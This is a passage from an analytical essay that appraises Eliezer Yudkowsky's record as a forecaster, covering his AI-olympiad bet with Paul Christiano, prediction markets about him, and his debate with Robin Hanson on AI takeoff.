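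### The rules and the disputed deadline

Yudkowsky and Christiano had taken their question from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the olympiad. The challenge required developers to release the AI's code before the contest began. Both men dropped this condition, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules on a related Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold, with no partial credit. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, and it would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems.

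The developers had to choose their software, settings and computers before seeing the problems. They could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best one. The AI could still produce many candidate proofs within its time limit if it chose which one to submit for each problem. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the olympiad.

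Yudkowsky's original wording was looser than Christiano's. He had given a 16% chance to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which an AI might show on past problems that it had not trained on. An AI built in November could meet that standard but would be too late for Christiano's version. Christiano said that he would have gone up to about 10% if an AI had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems, and much higher if it could attempt any past olympiad at any time. He was not keen on Yudkowsky claiming victory on a late attempt, but called it "not crazy".

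The difference affects the score even though no late attempt was needed. If both men were forecasting the version that Christiano would have given 10%, Yudkowsky earns log₂(0.16/0.10), or about two-thirds of a bit. If they were forecasting the stricter version, Yudkowsky might have given it less than 16%. But he had said *at least* 16%, and he never objected when Christiano restated the question in its strict form. One bit is a reasonable approximation.

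### The 2025 result

In 2024, DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold, solving four of the six problems for 28 points, though they took longer than human contestants are allowed. Christiano thought this matched his expectations fairly well, since he had always thought a machine might solve the more mechanical problems and get lucky with the gold threshold. He also admitted that public progress in AI mathematics since his forecast had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

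On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced, in posts that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly that year's threshold for gold. The model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and three former olympiad medallists had graded its proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that the olympiad's own coordinators had given the same score to a version of its Gemini model. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed problem 6.

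The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into results when the companies had not disclosed their methods in advance. A team that would struggle for bronze under normal conditions might reach gold if it had more time, submitted only the best of many attempts, or could withdraw quietly after a failure. Christiano had written his rules to exclude several of these advantages, but outsiders could not check everything the companies did. DeepMind's official marks at least removed the doubt about grading.

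Problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, so it also counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's definition. No AI is known to have solved the hardest problem in any of the earlier years, so the event he gave a 4% chance did not happen. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it, so Christiano earned no credit over him on that forecast. The commenter who thought winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem was right.

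### How the Manifold market settled

The market opened in February 2022, and one of its first traders pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, still far above either man's forecast. The price was about 69% after DeepMind's silver-level result in July 2024 and 82% early in 2025. It had fallen to 45% shortly before the 2025 result, and OpenAI's announcement raised it to 93%.

The market was to resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post said that it resolved YES and that Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky does not seem to have formally claimed victory, and under these rules he did not need to.

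The label "resolved Dec 9, N/A" on some copies of the market page refers to a parallel sweepstakes version, in which users could win prizes, and does not mean that Manifold voided the contest itself. According to a reply on Manifold, the site had set up the sweepstakes version in haste, and the criteria were not good enough for a sweepstakes market. That version ended in December 2024, seven months before any AI won gold.

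### How much credit Yudkowsky deserves

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. That describes Christiano's reasoning fairly, but he had given separate probabilities for an AI solving that problem and for one winning gold. His contest with Yudkowsky was about gold, and Yudkowsky won. The unsolved problem is a reason for Christiano to make the smaller of the changes he had promised.

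In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raises a different doubt about the significance of the gold medals. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, or "brutal". AI systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40, so on this evidence the medals showed that AI had become more reliable at writing complete proofs, but not that it could do a new kind of mathematics.

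Yudkowsky was therefore lucky in which problems were set. If a second hard problem had replaced one of the easier ones, both systems might have missed gold. But Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he raised his forecast to 8%, so the luck is no reason to rescore the contest. Epoch AI was also asking what people learned in July 2025, when traders already put the chance of gold near one-half. Yudkowsky and Christiano had made their forecasts more than three years earlier, and most of the surprise came between then and July 2025.

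The comparison with Christiano also leaves out other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The institute reported on social media that superforecasters gave olympiad gold by 2025 an average probability of 2.3%, compared with 8.6% for the experts who took part. The table applies Christiano's scoring rule to these and other forecasts, though the questions differed somewhat in wording.

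| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Credit relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | −1.8 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0 |
| Metaculus in November 2021 | 8% | 0 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | +0.1 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1 bit |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | +1.9 bits |

Yudkowsky did better than Metaculus, whose users he had mocked, and much better than the superforecasters. But the commenter who gave 30%, and called it "just an intuition", beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano thought most AI academics would have sided with him, but he was uneasy about holding the more extreme position and would have preferred to be nearer 50%.

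The result is better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about its smoothness. In early 2022 OpenAI had a program that could solve two old olympiad problems. DeepMind reached silver level in 2024, and two companies reached gold in 2025. Someone who expected smooth progress could accept these results and conclude only that he had underestimated its speed.

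## How his hits and misses have been tallied

The olympiad forecast is almost the only one of Yudkowsky's AI forecasts with both a stated probability and a settled result. People judging how far to trust him have therefore looked for other evidence, and they disagree mostly about what to count.

### Counting only scored forecasts

Jotto999 set the strictest standard, giving a forecaster credit only for predictions that are registered in advance, clear enough for everyone to agree on the outcome, stated with probabilities, and numerous enough that success is unlikely to be luck. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, insists that nobody can say when, and takes credit each time the market falls. By this standard Yudkowsky has no track record. His olympiad forecast would count, but it is only one, and the registry losses and the 2020 share purchase that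 commenters brought up add very little.

The quarrel began with two remarks Yudkowsky made on Twitter in the spring of 2022 about a Metaculus question on when a weak form of general AI would arrive. On 18 April, after the predicted date had moved about five years earlier, he wrote that other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered what Metaculus forecasters would say if asked to predict what their own forecast would be in three years. Within a month, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, the date had moved about another five years earlier. Yudkowsky remarked that his own view had not changed at all.

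In the comments on Jotto999's post, Yudkowsky argued that his April remark had implicitly predicted another shift within three years. He claimed it as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre replied that nobody can score an implicit prediction. If the forecast had not changed, Tyre argued, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question or, more probably, everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

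A user named artifex objected, more damagingly, that the prediction was too easy. Artifex gave an 80% chance that Metaculus's date for general AI would move at least five years closer at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years further away. Both could happen because the date fluctuates so much, and both did. The date was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 that September, and later 2038. If ordinary forecasters would have given an 80% chance to the shift Yudkowsky says he predicted, then even complete certainty would have gained him only log₂(1/0.8), or about a third of a bit, over them, compared with three times as much from his olympiad prediction.

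Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus is sound in principle, since anyone who can predict which way their estimate will move should move it now. But the reaction to Gato is a poor example. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, explained that he moved his date from 2034 to 2026 because he had doubted that anybody would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, as the question required, and Gato showed that somebody would. His update doesn't show that he had been slow to notice the general progress of AI.

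Daniel Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed a great forecasting record in any of the quoted remarks, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Metaculus users should have changed their forecasts earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. As he remembered the debates of ten years before, Yudkowsky was at the extreme end of opinion in thinking that AI was important and coming fairly soon, and events had since moved towards that view. Even so, Kokotajlo thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over Yudkowsky or himself, and he called Yudkowsky's tweets rude and obnoxious.

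The strict standard leaves out much that people reasonably want to know. In remarks passed on by another commenter, Elizabeth van Nostrand argued that precise forecasts suit only a small share of problems, often not the most important ones. An investor may know that a stock is overpriced but be unable to profit because he cannot tell when the price will fall. She also granted that precise forecasts are much harder to fake than vague ones. David Manheim, reviewing Jotto999's post for LessWrong, agreed with its main point but thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, since few others in that community have a substantial record either.

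Jotto999 therefore had a good case against Yudkowsky's boasting, but a much weaker one against his views, because a forecaster who publishes no probabilities may be excellent or terrible.

### Listing his failures

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, focuses on Yudkowsky's mistakes. Garfinkel wrote it in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel wanted readers to give that opinion no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

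Garfinkel regarded two of his examples as fairly clear-cut. In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it could destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it, so he hoped that superintelligence would come first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded. In 2001 Yudkowsky's organisation wrote that its final AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also announced a programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems no other language realistically could.

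Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build an AI that would then improve itself. When Hanson pressed him on how large the jump might be, he suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, doubling roughly every two and a half hours. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had large gaps.

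Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely make a better impression. A LessWrong reader asked why he had not chosen a fairer sample. He later explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage. He had meant to argue this, but he was not sure he could show that these beliefs were the main ones, and he did not want to spend the time on a proper count.

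The admission matters because a list of failures cannot show how often someone fails. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 90% will get about ten wrong, and a critic could list only those ten. Such a list can show whether the errors have something in common. In both of Garfinkel's clear cases, Yudkowsky expected a world-changing technology much too early, but his lost bet on AlphaGo was a mistake in the opposite direction.

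Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast and about 21 when his institute made the AI forecast. One critic compared Garfinkel's use of them to digging up school essays, and noted that the AI forecast was described as only a guess and dependent on funding. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also found the old belief strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

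I find neither side's account complete. I think Yudkowsky's youth partly excuses his forecasts of 1999 and 2001, but not what came later. In 2005, at about 25, he was still recruiting for a very small team that he hoped would build general AI from his own theory, and he was almost 30 when he debated Hanson.

Garfinkel's charge that Yudkowsky never took account of his early misses is too strong. In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky described his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted in 1999 that nanotechnological war would come before 2015 and self-improving AI in 2020. He wrote that he had at least been plainly wrong in a way he could notice, and had not avoided this by giving a very wide range of dates. But he objected to using the episode to argue about forecasts in general, and he did not discuss whether his present fears might repeat the mistake.

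### Whether originality matters more than calibration

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that developing groundbreaking ideas is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with cleaner records have never made a large claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but even after correcting for that, he would take Yudkowsky's ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something and the right figure is 45%, a funder choosing among very uncertain projects will often make the same choice either way.

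Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the figures can matter enormously. Suppose a funder wants to prevent human extinction from an engineered pandemic. That work matters only if AI does not kill everyone anyway. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that figure, the work matters in one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it matters in one out of two, so it is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo replied that a sensible funder would divide his money among several views of the world instead of letting a single probability decide everything.

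The spread of concern about AI risk since the 2000s supports Ngo's argument, which is a good reason to read Yudkowsky but a weaker reason to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel pointed out that by 2022 few people in this community still needed persuading to take AI risk seriously, and that their disagreement was over whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel later conceded that his essay had not done enough to support its conclusion about whom to trust. He said he would have added caveats to one of his examples or dropped it. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky leans towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

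### Scoring the debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson in their debate, judged by what happened next. Comparing the two men is a fairer test than listing failures, because both wrote about the same questions at the same time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) took its cases from a single collection of the debate, about 700 pages long, to limit cherry-picking. For each disagreement, it considered whose readers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

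| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looks better in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a huge hand-built store of facts a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a narrow margin | Yudkowsky, very probably |
| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson, though less clearly than in 2023 |
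| Can AI projects easily use each other's advances? | No | Yes | Hanson on methods, disputed on learned knowledge |
| Who will build advanced AI? | A small team | A large industry | Hanson so far |
| How will takeoff go? | One AI pulls far ahead within weeks or hours | The whole economy speeds up together | Unsettled |

Yudkowsky's clearest win concerns Cyc, a project whose staff have spent decades entering facts about the world by hand. Hanson admired the project and predicted, in a line quoted by Zack Davis, that AIs able to use Cyc "should be feasible well before" AIs able to use random human writing. Language models, which learn from ordinary text, have plainly proved him wrong. The case for general methods grew stronger at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, where language models won gold without tools. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed specialised mathematical systems to win silver.

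Christiano also judged that Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on timelines. Hanson had asked specialists how far their fields had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated that AI would reach it in about three centuries. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, put progress in analogical reasoning at 5%, which would imply 400 years in total. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she had studied, and it got nine right. Progress since then has made an estimate of centuries even less plausible.

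Hanson's strongest case is on computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human. But deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, and most later advances also needed far more computing power. Some readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought this verdict too harsh on Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the key papers of the following decade than from a shipment of modern chips. Another thought Yudkowsky would have a substantial win if a small model matched one ten times its size from the previous generation. That has since happened repeatedly, so he deserves some credit on algorithms. But the companies that build the small models generally use enormous computers to find their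 improvements.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether one AI could use what another had learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored this point for Hanson, since engineers can attach a language model to an image model and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. A surprised commenter would have scored it for Yudkowsky, because most developers still train new systems from scratch. Merging works best when both networks started from the same partly trained model, which rules out most pairs. Hanson has a stronger case on sharing methods, because nearly every leading company now uses the same basic kind of network and can copy a rival's published improvement.

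### Small teams and the speed of takeoff

Christiano thought a small group taking over the world looked even less plausible in 2022 than in 2008, because AI projects already cost billions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that about 30 people worked at OpenAI when it released its language model GPT-2, and that ten good people could probably keep close to the leaders. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names in the credits for GPT-4, which Habryka accepted as evidence against his view. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which was further evidence for Hanson's view.

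Yudkowsky's view could still turn out to be right. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), defends a version in which a small team discovers a new kind of AI, closer to how the human brain learns, and takes it from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He guesses that training it would take only about one gaming graphics card. A reader replied that the success of language models is the main reason anyone expects AI soon, so if they turn out to be a dead end, the next breakthrough may be decades away. This is awkward for Yudkowsky too, because he gets credit for expecting AI early largely thanks to systems that need far more computing power than he thought necessary.

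The speed of takeoff is harder to score. In the debate Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours, but blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Yudkowsky's view as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. A two-year jump would fit Alexander's version but contradict what Yudkowsky said in the debate. So far, leading companies have stayed close together, as when OpenAI and DeepMind reached the same olympiad score within days of each other. They also sell their coding tools widely, which Christiano regarded as closer to Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected the jump only once AI could do most of the work of improving itself, so this evidence counts against him only a little.

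*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Christiano agreed with many of the individual verdicts but thought Yudkowsky's general view had held up better, though not on every important point. The two assessments differ mainly in how much weight they give each question. Christiano counts Hanson's long timelines heavily against him, while *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats the question of whether AI or brain copies would come first as minor evidence, because Hanson and Yudkowsky had both said they were very unsure about dates. There is no rule for choosing the right weights after the event. One reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if readers still argue about whether it came true.

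### Profiles and markets about Yudkowsky

Metaculus' *Eliezer Yudkowsky* is a page for collecting his important public predictions and comparing them with the community's forecasts on related questions. That would solve the problem of weights, since each forecast would be scored separately. But when niplav checked the page in 2022, none of the predictions had resolved. Somebody also has to turn his remarks into precise questions, and he may not agree that the questions match what he said.

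Even a long record on Metaculus would need careful reading. Total points favour people who spend a lot of time on the site, and average points per question penalise those who enter many forecasts and never revise them. Jotto999, who had forecast on 1,114 questions and left most of those forecasts unrevised, preferred to compare each forecast with the community's at the time it was made. Yudkowsky could be compared in this way if he answered a few dozen questions.

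Manifold users have bet on how Yudkowsky will behave, including whether he would admit he was wrong if machines took over most of the economy and everyone survived. Unlike a bet on extinction, a bet on that question can pay either side, so even traders who expect doom can bet according to their beliefs.

The price is an estimate of how likely Yudkowsky would be to admit error in that future, and has almost nothing to do with how likely that future is. It is also hard to interpret, because traders might bet against an admission if they think he is stubborn or would have a good excuse. For example, his prediction would not have been wrong if somebody had first made a breakthrough in AI safety. He could also say that the machines were not yet smart enough to be dangerous.

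Another Manifold question is whether he will give up Bayesianism, the doctrine that beliefs should be probabilities, revised by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The price reflects how attached traders think he is to a philosophy he has taught for most of his career, not how well he forecasts.
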